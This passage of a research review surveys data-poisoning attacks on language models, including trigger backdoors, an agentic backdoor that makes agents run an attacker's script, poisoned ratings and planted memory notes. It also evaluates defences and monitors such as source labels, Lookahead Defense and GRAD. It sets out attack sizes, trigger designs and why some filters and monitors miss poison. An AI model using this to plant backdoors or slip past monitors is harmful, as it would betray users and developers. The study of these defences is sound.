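Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractical amount to write and publish. To test whether the percentage matters, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

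Souly and colleagues tried to create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the output had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

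The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model to a particular purpose. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well with 1,000 clean examples and with 100,000.

### Why a percentage is the wrong measure

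In Kloft and Laskov's detector, honest inputs pulled the centroid back, so the attacker's share of the inputs limited how far the centroid could move. This correction probably does not work against a trigger phrase that appears in no honest document, because no amount of clean text shows the model what should follow the trigger.

A fixed limit on the poisoned share of training data can protect a small model but leave a large one exposed. If a developer tolerates a share of 0.001%, the 600-million-parameter model's limit is 120,000 poisoned tokens, or about 70 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, which is too few to produce the behaviour. The 13-billion-parameter model's limit is 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as the attack needs. A filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents only raises the number the attacker has to plant from 250 to 25,000.

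Share does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction *ε* of the pretraining text at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

*C* × *ε*^*a*

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here nearly every clean document helps to correct the damage, so diluting the poison works. It does nothing to show that a trigger is absent.

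In some cases, clean data even makes a planted behaviour stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but training one model on another's output can pass on habits that the text doesn't show. A second copy of the model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

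Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so training cannot separate the two and mostly links the German to the task. The clean examples show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the thing that predicts it. In a simple regression model of this, the fraction of the habit that appears when someone mentions the name is

1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

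where *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* the number of clean ones, *q* how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones (from 0 to 1), and *a* and *c* are constants. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the values Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises this to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples the result could never exceed about 6%, so the attacker still needs a minimum number. In the experiments, that minimum was about 500.

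The effect depended on the kind of clean data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the models produced no German. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models. More clean data weakened the effect again when the poisoned share was very low.

### Whether the behaviour survives later training

Developers follow pretraining with *post-training*, which teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, though they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

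In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The poisoned data was meant to make the agents download and run a script from the attacker's website when they encountered a trigger. The trigger was a string of rare characters in one version and, in the other, any file path containing a particular company's name, which could come up in an innocent request.

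Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command. By this generous measure, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of tasks in the largest model and 13.1% in the smallest. The rare-character trigger worked on 10.5% of tasks in the largest model. Reducing the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, cut the rare-character trigger's success rate to 1.4%, though this result comes from a single training run.

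Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An amount of text that reliably made models produce gibberish therefore had only a faint effect when the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive post-training. There is good evidence that the number of documents needed is nearly constant for simple behaviours, but 250 is not enough for every behaviour.

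### Changing opinions without a trigger

An attacker may instead want to change what a model tells everyone about some subject. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's preferred company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

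| Model with 1.3 billion parameters | No poison | 0.001% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| After instruction training | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Instruction training on clean data removed most of the bias. The remaining 2 or 3 points could be due to chance, because the test had 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, about 40% of the bias remained.

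Before instruction training, the number of poisoned tokens seems to have mattered more than their share of the training text. Poisoning 0.01% of the smallest model's text, about 260,000 tokens, raised the preference by 9.5 points, while poisoning only 0.001% of the largest model's text, about 520,000 tokens, raised it by 11.2 points. This fits the earlier explanation for triggers, because little of the unpoisoned text on the web compares Citroën with Renault, and the rest doesn't correct a bias between them. Opinions on rarely discussed subjects are likely to be the easiest to change.

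In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of real propaganda. They gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, followed by standard post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, as did random Chinese web text.

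Unlike the company preferences, this bias survived post-training. That may be because the articles came late in training, because the original model had seen little Chinese, or because English post-training did little to change its answers in Chinese. The experiment does not show that 6,400 articles scattered through an ordinary pretraining set would have the same effect.

Evidence about commercial models is less direct. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large open training set shared long passages with state-coordinated media, and that commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from that media. They also compared 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. In countries with less media freedom, models gave more favourable answers about the government in that language than in English. This is a correlation, and the governments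 may not have intended to influence AI. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern in a newer audit of GPT-5.5.

### Changing facts through ratings

Users who rate answers have less control than people who publish text, because they can reward or punish only what the model has written. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that this limit does little to stop an attacker. In its simulations, an attacker asks questions in a way that makes the model sometimes give a true answer and sometimes a false one, then rates the false ones highly. Training on these ratings makes the model more likely to give the false answer even when someone asks the question normally.

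Hillel and colleagues mainly used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Of the 2,000 rated answers in the training set, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. One false claim was that an imaginary animal called a wag lives in Africa.

To find an upper limit, they first assumed an attacker with privileged access who could write the false answers directly into the training data. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. An attacker rating answers as an ordinary user raised the multiple-choice figure from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker's prompts also included the question others would later ask. General ability, measured by a short version of a standard exam, hardly changed in either case.

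The ordinary-user attack was much weaker in open-ended answers. With up to 5,000 rated answers, 40% of them poisoned, the model still gave its original answers about imaginary animals and financial news. With 10,000, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, perhaps because the model could already use the insecure method and training only had to make it do so more often. After training on the standard set of 2,000 rated answers, it wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tests.

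The number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share. In multiple-choice tests about false financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the success rate from 34% to 73%. The training method also mattered. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from separate good and bad ratings. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the false claim about imaginary animals appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but the multiple-choice figure is far below 51%.

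### Limiting and filtering web text

Standard data cleaning already removes most planted text. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would survive if an attacker posted comments on web pages, by inserting comments into saved copies of pages instead of real sites. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Software that extracts the main text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

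0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training set, or about 6,300 if they looked only for pages with comments. The attack might still not match the results with 250 documents, because those documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the comments only about 38 words.

The filters were not very good at detecting poison. They let through 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so their decisions seem to have depended mainly on the rest of the page. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, and it is unlikely to help against Hu and colleagues' attack either, because that attack uses poisoned documents generated from 10,000 topics and up to 50 styles.

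Looking for suspicious formats has a similar weakness. Some of Hu and colleagues' documents imitated conversations with an AI agent, which a filter could look for. Others stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. The prose worked much better, succeeding on 92.7% of tasks in the largest model with the file-path trigger, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations.

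Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about companies. False claims can survive rewriting because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the text, whether or not it is true.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that work on the training data, including a language model that reviewed the examples and removed suspicious ones. In one version, this model received a full description of the attack and its target. The study concludes that poisoning can survive such defences. This is discouraging because real defenders would usually know much less about the attack.

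Developers can limit the sources of their training data, which doesn't require them to recognize poisoned text. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from pages, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find new user-submitted text, but they did not measure how well these defenses work. Stripping comments should stop the attack they studied, though it would also remove honest discussion. A list of banned websites would be less effective against state media, because only 12% of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web.

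### Limiting and filtering ratings

A developer knows more about ratings than about web text, because each rating comes from an account. Suppose the developer counts at most five ratings per account towards each new version of the model. An attacker would then need 20 accounts to supply 100 poisoned ratings, and 40 to supply 200. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a cap, but judging by these figures, it would probably stop a single careless user and only inconvenience someone with many cheap fake accounts.

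A limit for each subject may be more useful. Among 10,000 ordinary ratings, very few will concern any one financial claim, so 100 ratings that all favour the same unusual answer should stand out if the developer groups ratings by meaning. Grouping by exact wording would not be enough, because Hillel and colleagues' attack worked at least as well when the attacker varied the prompts. The developer could also exclude ratings of answers that merely repeat a statement from the user's prompt, which would catch the published attack but probably not every variation of it.

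Researchers have developed several ways to filter ratings or reduce their influence. *SAFER* (2025) lists methods that use simple rules or compare the judgments of several models. These filters may need to detect small amounts of poisoned data, since the same review describes attacks that planted a backdoor with 0.5% poisoned data or manipulated a model by reversing 0.3% of the ratings. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical result that an attacker who can only add ratings may need to add many to mislead a model. Both findings can be true because planting one behaviour takes less poisoned data than controlling a model's behaviour in general.

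Many methods for training on a fixed set of ratings assume that mistakes in the ratings are random rather than introduced consistently by an attacker. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies this gap and proposes versions of DPO that account for a limited number of deliberately reversed ratings.

### Testing each new version

General benchmarks are almost useless for finding these attacks. The largest poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' experiments averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. In the privileged version of the ratings attack, the model's exam score fell from 63.2% to 62.9% while it learned to repeat a false claim almost every time.

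Tests of specific claims are more informative. Before releasing a model trained on new ratings, the developer can ask it about the subjects those ratings covered and compare its answers with those of a much older version. The test should include both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Multiple-choice questions are more sensitive, and would have exposed the claim about the imaginary animal when open-ended answers still looked normal. Open-ended questions better show whether users would see the false claim.

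A hidden trigger is harder to test for, because without it Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. But the file-path trigger worked as well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents as on those that were, so a tester who tried any path with the company's name could have found it. Since nobody can try every possible trigger, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by requiring human approval for risky ones. This does not require knowing the trigger, but it works only for harmful actions that someone can recognize.

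The developer also has to test the model trained on the final mixture of data. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, each poisoned example showed an AI cheating on a task after an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. A model trained on these examples alone gave harmful answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when that instruction was present. The figure was 15.7% when the same kind of examples made up a fifth of the training set and the rest showed ordinary behaviour. Testing a model trained only on a suspicious batch could therefore make the batch look safer than it is.

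Removing the distinguishing feature may work better. When Clarke and colleagues deleted all the names from the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest standardizing templates and removing tags that identify a source before mixing data, though they have not tested this as a general defence.

### Penalizing updates that weaken safe behaviour

Many companies fine-tune open models released by others. An attacker can prepare such a model so that it refuses harmful requests at first but starts to comply after it is fine-tuned on harmless data. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Lookahead Defense to prevent this.

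The method exploits the attacker's need to make the released model look safe. Before fine-tuning, the user collects the model's own responses to 50 harmful requests. The model also rewrites each request as a harmless one on a similar subject. At every training step, the method works out roughly what the next update would do and adds a penalty to the usual training error:

*μ* × average of [max(0, *A*) + max(0, *B*)]

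*A* measures how much less likely the saved response would become on the harmful request, and *B* measures how much more likely it would become on the harmless one. *μ* sets the strength of the penalty. Both changes are relative to the released model, so many small steps in the wrong direction add up to a large penalty. An update that makes neither problem worse than it was at release gets no penalty.

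The second term discourages *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three poisoned models on school mathematics problems, with these results:

| Model | Harmful answers, no defence | Harmful answers, Lookahead | Over-refusal, no defence | Over-refusal, Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.5% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
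| OLMo-3-7B | 82.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

Mathematics scores stayed close to those from ordinary fine-tuning. Simply mixing safe responses into the training data reduced harmful answers slightly further, to 0.5% or less, but raised over-refusal to between 20% and 56%. For Qwen3-4B, leaving out the harmless versions of the requests raised over-refusal from 2.0% to 25.6%.

The defence also remained effective over repeated training. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics, then medical questions, then programming, using the same 50 examples throughout. The share of harmful answers never exceeded 1.5%, whereas without the defence it was 73% at the end. The defence was less effective for agents that act on what they see on a screen, one of which still took harmful actions in 14.2% of tests, down from 80.3%.

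Lookahead Defense protects the behaviour in its saved examples, which in these experiments was mostly refusing harmful requests. It would probably do little against ratings that teach a model about an imaginary animal, because the model can learn this without becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests. A developer could try saving verified answers to factual questions and penalizing updates that make them less likely, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. The developer would also have to update the saved answers whenever the facts changed.

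## Protecting a language model's memory and its beliefs in long conversations

A language model's answers can change while its parameters stay the same, because they also depend on its *context*, which includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, saved notes and any documents the model has looked up. As the conversation grows, the instructions become a smaller part of the context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models drift significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly for this reason. A new conversation undoes the change, except for anything carried over in the saved notes.

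### Answers before and after long exposure

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after having them talk or read for a while. They also set tasks in which the choice of a tool implied an opinion, to see whether the models' actions changed as well.

In some tests, another model deliberately pressured the tested model by arguing the opposite side for up to ten rounds, on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that might or might not be safe to answer. In the others, the tested model did ordinary work, either reading up to 80,000 words of political writing or researching a political topic on the web, and answered 51 political survey questions before and after. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

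| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

Pressure seems to shift models much more than reading does, but the two halves of the experiment used different questions, so the columns are not strictly comparable. The GPT-5 figures also overstate the harm, because some of GPT-5's changes were probably towards more caution. Claude often refused the doubtful requests and tended to convince GPT-5 that they were dangerous.

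After reading, the models changed many answers in both directions. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers, but its net shift was 7.2 percentage points towards conservative positions after conservative texts and 1.4 points towards progressive positions after progressive ones. A model may also answer a borderline question differently when simply asked twice. Even so, reading consistently moved the models' stated opinions towards the politics of the text.

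The models' actions did not always change along with their answers. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 25.6% of its actions but only 13.0% of its answers. Under persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed their answers mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. An operator who monitors only what a model says could miss changes in what it does.

Geng and colleagues also tried to find out which sentences changed the models' answers. In a smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, and still changed 90% when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. They conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information. That may be right, but 200 sentences are a small part of a book, and the rest could still contain relevant arguments. These models are more than a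 year old, and the percentages may not hold for their successors.

### What gets stored, and where it resurfaces

An attacker can get false notes into an assistant's memory by planting text in an email, web page or shared file that the assistant reads. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The planted content was still in memory after the first task in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it caused the intended harm in a later task.

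In one example, an agent reads in a document that a temporary payment procedure is valid until June 30, but saves the procedure without the date. In July, the missing date leads it to pay an invoice to an obsolete account.

Planted notes mostly affect later tasks on the same subject. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested notes meant to change what an assistant says. The memory system retrieved them for 90% to 95% of related conversations and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. Once retrieved, they influenced 42% to 85% of the related conversations, depending on the model, and at most 6% of the unrelated ones. A general test of the assistant would usually miss a planted note, so the tester has to ask about the subject of each note.

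The design of the memory system also matters. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes more readily helps agents with long tasks but also exposes them to more poisoning. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) found that all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, but the effects on later behaviour differed greatly between systems.

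Memory can also cause harm when nobody is attacking. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied two commercial products that condense conversations into stored facts. When someone tentatively remarked that a user called Alice had become an administrator, both products stored the remark as a plain fact every time. Agents then granted Alice access she should not have had. When the remark had once been true but was corrected in a session the agent never saw, the agent still granted 69% to 75% of her requests.

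Kwon found that the agents' decisions depended on how confident a note sounded and little on its source. They acted on "Alice's clearance is admin" just as readily when the note attributed it to a user (with one partial exception) or falsely to an official system. When the note included "probably", two Claude models granted nothing and the other three models granted much less. Keeping the original wording therefore prevents some honest mistakes, but an attacker can still write a confident lie.

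### Labelling each memory with its source

Screening notes by their content can miss false ones, because a false account number looks like a true one. Any screen that judges one input at a time has this weakness. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a content screen rejected none of 360 planted memories. The alternative is to record where each note came from and limit what notes from outside sources can do.

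Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested this on six current models acting as an office assistant. Over 60 sessions, the assistant learned details about 20 invented companies, some from its user and some from outside documents, and had to make payments or send reports. Each model faced 150 planted items. In one condition the model could see which notes came from outside. In another, the software also enforced rules:

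- A note from outside cannot trigger an action until the user has confirmed it.
- A value the user stated overrides any other.
- The software never merges trusted notes with untrusted ones.
- Unconfirmed outside notes expire after 20 sessions.

The table gives the percentage of planted items that caused a wrong action and, when there was no attack, the percentage of requests the assistant completed correctly without involving the user.

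| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: labels shown | Attacks: rules enforced | Completed: no defence | Completed: labels shown | Completed: rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
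| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

Showing the labels was nearly enough for four of the models but clearly not for Llama. An operator can't be sure in advance whether labels will be enough for a new version, so enforcement is safer.

Enforcement also caused fewer problems for the careful models than labels alone did. Without the rule against merging, the software combined the user's answers with old outside notes on the same subject, and the result inherited the notes' untrusted label and expiry date. The assistant then asked for the same detail again. In this condition, 80 of Gemini's 155 questions to the user were about something the user had already supplied.

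The 86% figure comes from the design of the test. The 105 requests included 15 genuine facts from outside, and each required one exchange with the user the first time the assistant needed it. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts an assistant relies on, rather than on how much work it does. Motwani's planted texts were simple and were not designed to get around the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

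An assistant also has to preserve labels when it summarizes notes. If it condenses ten trusted notes and one untrusted note into a single entry, distrusting the whole entry wastes the ten trusted ones. *MemLineage* (2026) keeps a signed record of each note's origin and a weighted graph of how much each note contributed to others.

### Separating claims from instructions

An assistant can use outside documents as evidence without taking instructions from them. If a supplier writes "Our account number has changed," the assistant can store that as a claim the supplier made. But "Always send a copy of invoices to this address" is an instruction, and an outside document has no authority to give one.

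Developers often try to protect a model's memory through the prompt, by marking outside text as untrusted and telling the model not to save memories because of instructions in that text. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the results varied widely by model. Using both measures together cut the rate at which planted notes got into memory from 89% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 99% to 16% for GPT-5.4, but only from 96% to 68% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

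Refusing instructions is not enough to protect a model. With no defence, Claude Sonnet 5.5 carried out none of Motwani's planted instructions, but it acted on 86% of the false claims that filled a gap in what the user had told it.

### Confirmation and expiry

Kwon shows why some independent check is necessary. Telling agents not to trust their memory eliminated wrong decisions, but the agents then referred every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. Once they could also consult a staff directory, the three models tested made every decision correctly. The directory was correct by design, so this does not show what happens when the second source is also wrong.

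The confirmation must be independent. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes attackers who fake agreement between sources, exploiting the same mistake as counting repeated items from one source as separate evidence. Existing defences let through up to 68% of attacks that disguised a note's origin. A system that fixed each note's authority when the note was written, and required confirmation that fake identities could not supply, stopped all of these attacks.

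Asking the user is the simplest form of confirmation, but it depends on the user paying attention. In Motwani's test, a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten let 5% of attacks on Llama succeed, and one who approved half let 15% succeed. Models that declined to use untrusted notes never asked the user to approve a bad request.

*MemTX* (2026) borrows a rule from databases and treats every new memory as tentative until something has validated it. This matters most when several agents share a memory, because one agent can act on another's unchecked note and issue a refund or make a booking that nobody can reverse.

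Expiry limits how long a planted note can stay in memory, but it also removes true facts. In the three models that had lost nothing before Motwani's rules were enforced, the rules left 1% to 4% of requests without a needed detail. Forgetting whatever seems least useful avoids some of this loss but doesn't remove poison, because a planted note can look very useful. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), planted notes succeeded about 80% of the time under such a rule. When the system also considered each note's source, planted notes stopped succeeding, and the amount of poison in memory fell to a fifth within three rounds while genuine notes stayed. An attacker who could forge a note's origin regained some success.

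Poison is hard to remove after an attack. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to clean up their memories, the agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but removed it and kept every legitimate memory they should have kept in only 56.1%. Recording the source of each memory helps. In Motwani's tests, 67% to 93% of the planted items that assistants had saved without sources remained after the operator withdrew the documents they came from, compared with none of the items saved with sources.

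### Comparison with a fresh copy

Because the parameters have not changed, an operator can always give the same request to a fresh copy of the model with an empty context and compare the answers. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to measure the harm from ordinary notes. In one of their examples, a medical office's assistant answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another diabetic patient's records.

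Al-Tawaha and colleagues first ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from an employee of the energy company Enron as it approached collapse. The assistant gave more unsafe replies over time, but so did a copy without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved the memory at several points and tested each saved version with the same requests. They attributed an unsafe reply to memory only if the copy without memory replied safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored note. By this stricter measure, harm still rose as notes accumulated.

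They also built a monitor that checks the retrieved notes before the model replies. It caught 97.0% of violations in one group of held-out requests and 98.4% in another. These figures do not account for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every request would score 100%.

The same comparison can reveal shifts in opinion. An operator can ask the same questions of a fresh copy of the model and of a duplicate of the long conversation, which keeps the test out of the real conversation. Asking the fresh copy twice shows how many answers change by chance. The answers will also differ on anything the user has legitimately explained, so the most useful questions are those that the conversation gave no good reason to answer differently.

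### Monitoring how memories and actions relate

Several notes that are harmless individually can mislead a model when combined. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks on new notes mainly dealt with the most obvious attacks, and that no single type of defence covered both these attacks and notes that do harm only in combination or under certain conditions. One defence is to check notes against each other for consensus, but *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that this method compares lines of reasoning, which a plain stored fact does not have.

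In *GRAD*, Song, Du and colleagues (2026) instead examine the whole sequence of an agent's operations. The system represents each operation, such as reading a file, saving a summary or preparing a payment, as a point in a graph. It links consecutive operations, as well as operations whose type and wording suggest they are related. A neural network passes information along the links and gives the graph a risk score. If the score is too high, the system blocks the next action and the agent has to find another plan.

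GRAD did best on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. It detected 95.4% of them and raised false alarms on 13.8% of harmless cases. At those rates, if one task in a hundred were an attack, only about one alarm in 15 would be real. GRAD detected 52.0% of attacks that used poisoned tool content, with a false alarm rate of 14.1%. On a third set, it detected 83.3% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 58.0%.

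Song and colleagues also ran two agents with and without the defence, and compared the defence with a monitor that uses a language model to review past requests. Each percentage comes from 20 runs.

| Agent's model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | None | 35% | 100% | 50% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Monitor | 0% | 50% | 25% |
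| DeepSeek Flash | GRAD | 0% | 75% | 80% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | None | 30% | 90% | 45% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Monitor | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | GRAD | 10% | 40% | 30% |

Losing a quarter to more than half of harmless tasks would be unacceptable in most products. It is also unclear how much the graph contributes. GRAD clearly beat a simpler network that read the operations in order on the original test cases, but did slightly worse than that network on 47 newly generated groups of cases. The evidence on memory poisoning is weaker still, because the wording of the examples in the two test sets could reveal which were attacks.

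Defences that monitor only the memory can reduce accuracy much less. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of them on ordinary conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. However, the defence that checked notes at retrieval withheld at least one note for 14.9% of questions, and a blind review judged only 2 of 50 such decisions justified.

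### Models that refuse correction

A model that nobody can talk out of a true answer may also keep a false one, and stored notes can cause this. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu (2026) gave models an outdated note along with a tool that always had the correct value. Larger models resisted a plain outdated note but were most affected by one made to look recent. Adding information about the note helped every model but was enough only for the larger ones. Resolving the conflict between the note and the tool before the model saw it worked for all four models.

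Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to do both. Two small models discussed trivia questions for up to four turns, and at each turn they produced several alternative replies, so that every discussion branched like a tree. Each reply then received a score:

score = 1 if the reply's answer is correct, otherwise 0, + the scores of all the replies directly after it

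A reply that only says "I disagree" can score well if it leads to correct answers later. Training used direct preference optimization (DPO) to favour the higher-scoring of two replies. The training set contained equal numbers of pairs in which the better reply resisted a wrong answer and pairs in which it accepted a right one.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B on new discussions, half of them meant to talk the model out of a correct answer and half to talk it out of a wrong one.

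| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only for resistance nearly destroyed the model's ability to accept corrections, and in some runs the model refused to answer questions at all. Part of this damage would not have shown up in a test of resistance alone. On a separate misinformation test, the resistant model did best, adopting 15% of false claims, compared with 23% for the balanced model and 61% for the original.

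Asking "Are you sure?" cut the original model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%, but after balanced training its accuracy stayed at about 73%. When the original model worked with a weaker one, its performance could fall nearly to the weaker model's level, depending on which model went first. Balanced training removed most of that effect.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a smaller trained model changed its answer when it rated the new answer as likely and its own as unlikely. The other speaker's confidence made no significant difference. This improves on Kwon's agents, which obeyed whatever sounded confident. However, a model's estimates of likelihood come from its training, so it may still reject a true correction about something that has changed since. The training discussions were also much shorter than the ten rounds in Geng and colleagues' experiment and covered only questions with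 known answers.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended balanced training to safety. Their version raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54% and made the model more receptive to valid corrections. They found that newer open models were increasingly inclined to agree with the user, so developers cannot assume this problem will disappear as models improve.

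## Measuring what the defences cost in lost learning

The model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained only to resist persuasion also rejected most valid corrections. Other defences have a milder form of the same problem, because they reduce the effect of anything that looks like an attack, including some legitimate inputs.

The main risks of a defence are that the system learns more slowly, does badly on rare cases, ignores honest newcomers, or rejects a genuine change in the world. Average accuracy can hide the last three, just as it can hide an attack on a single topic.

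### Running the defence when nobody is attacking

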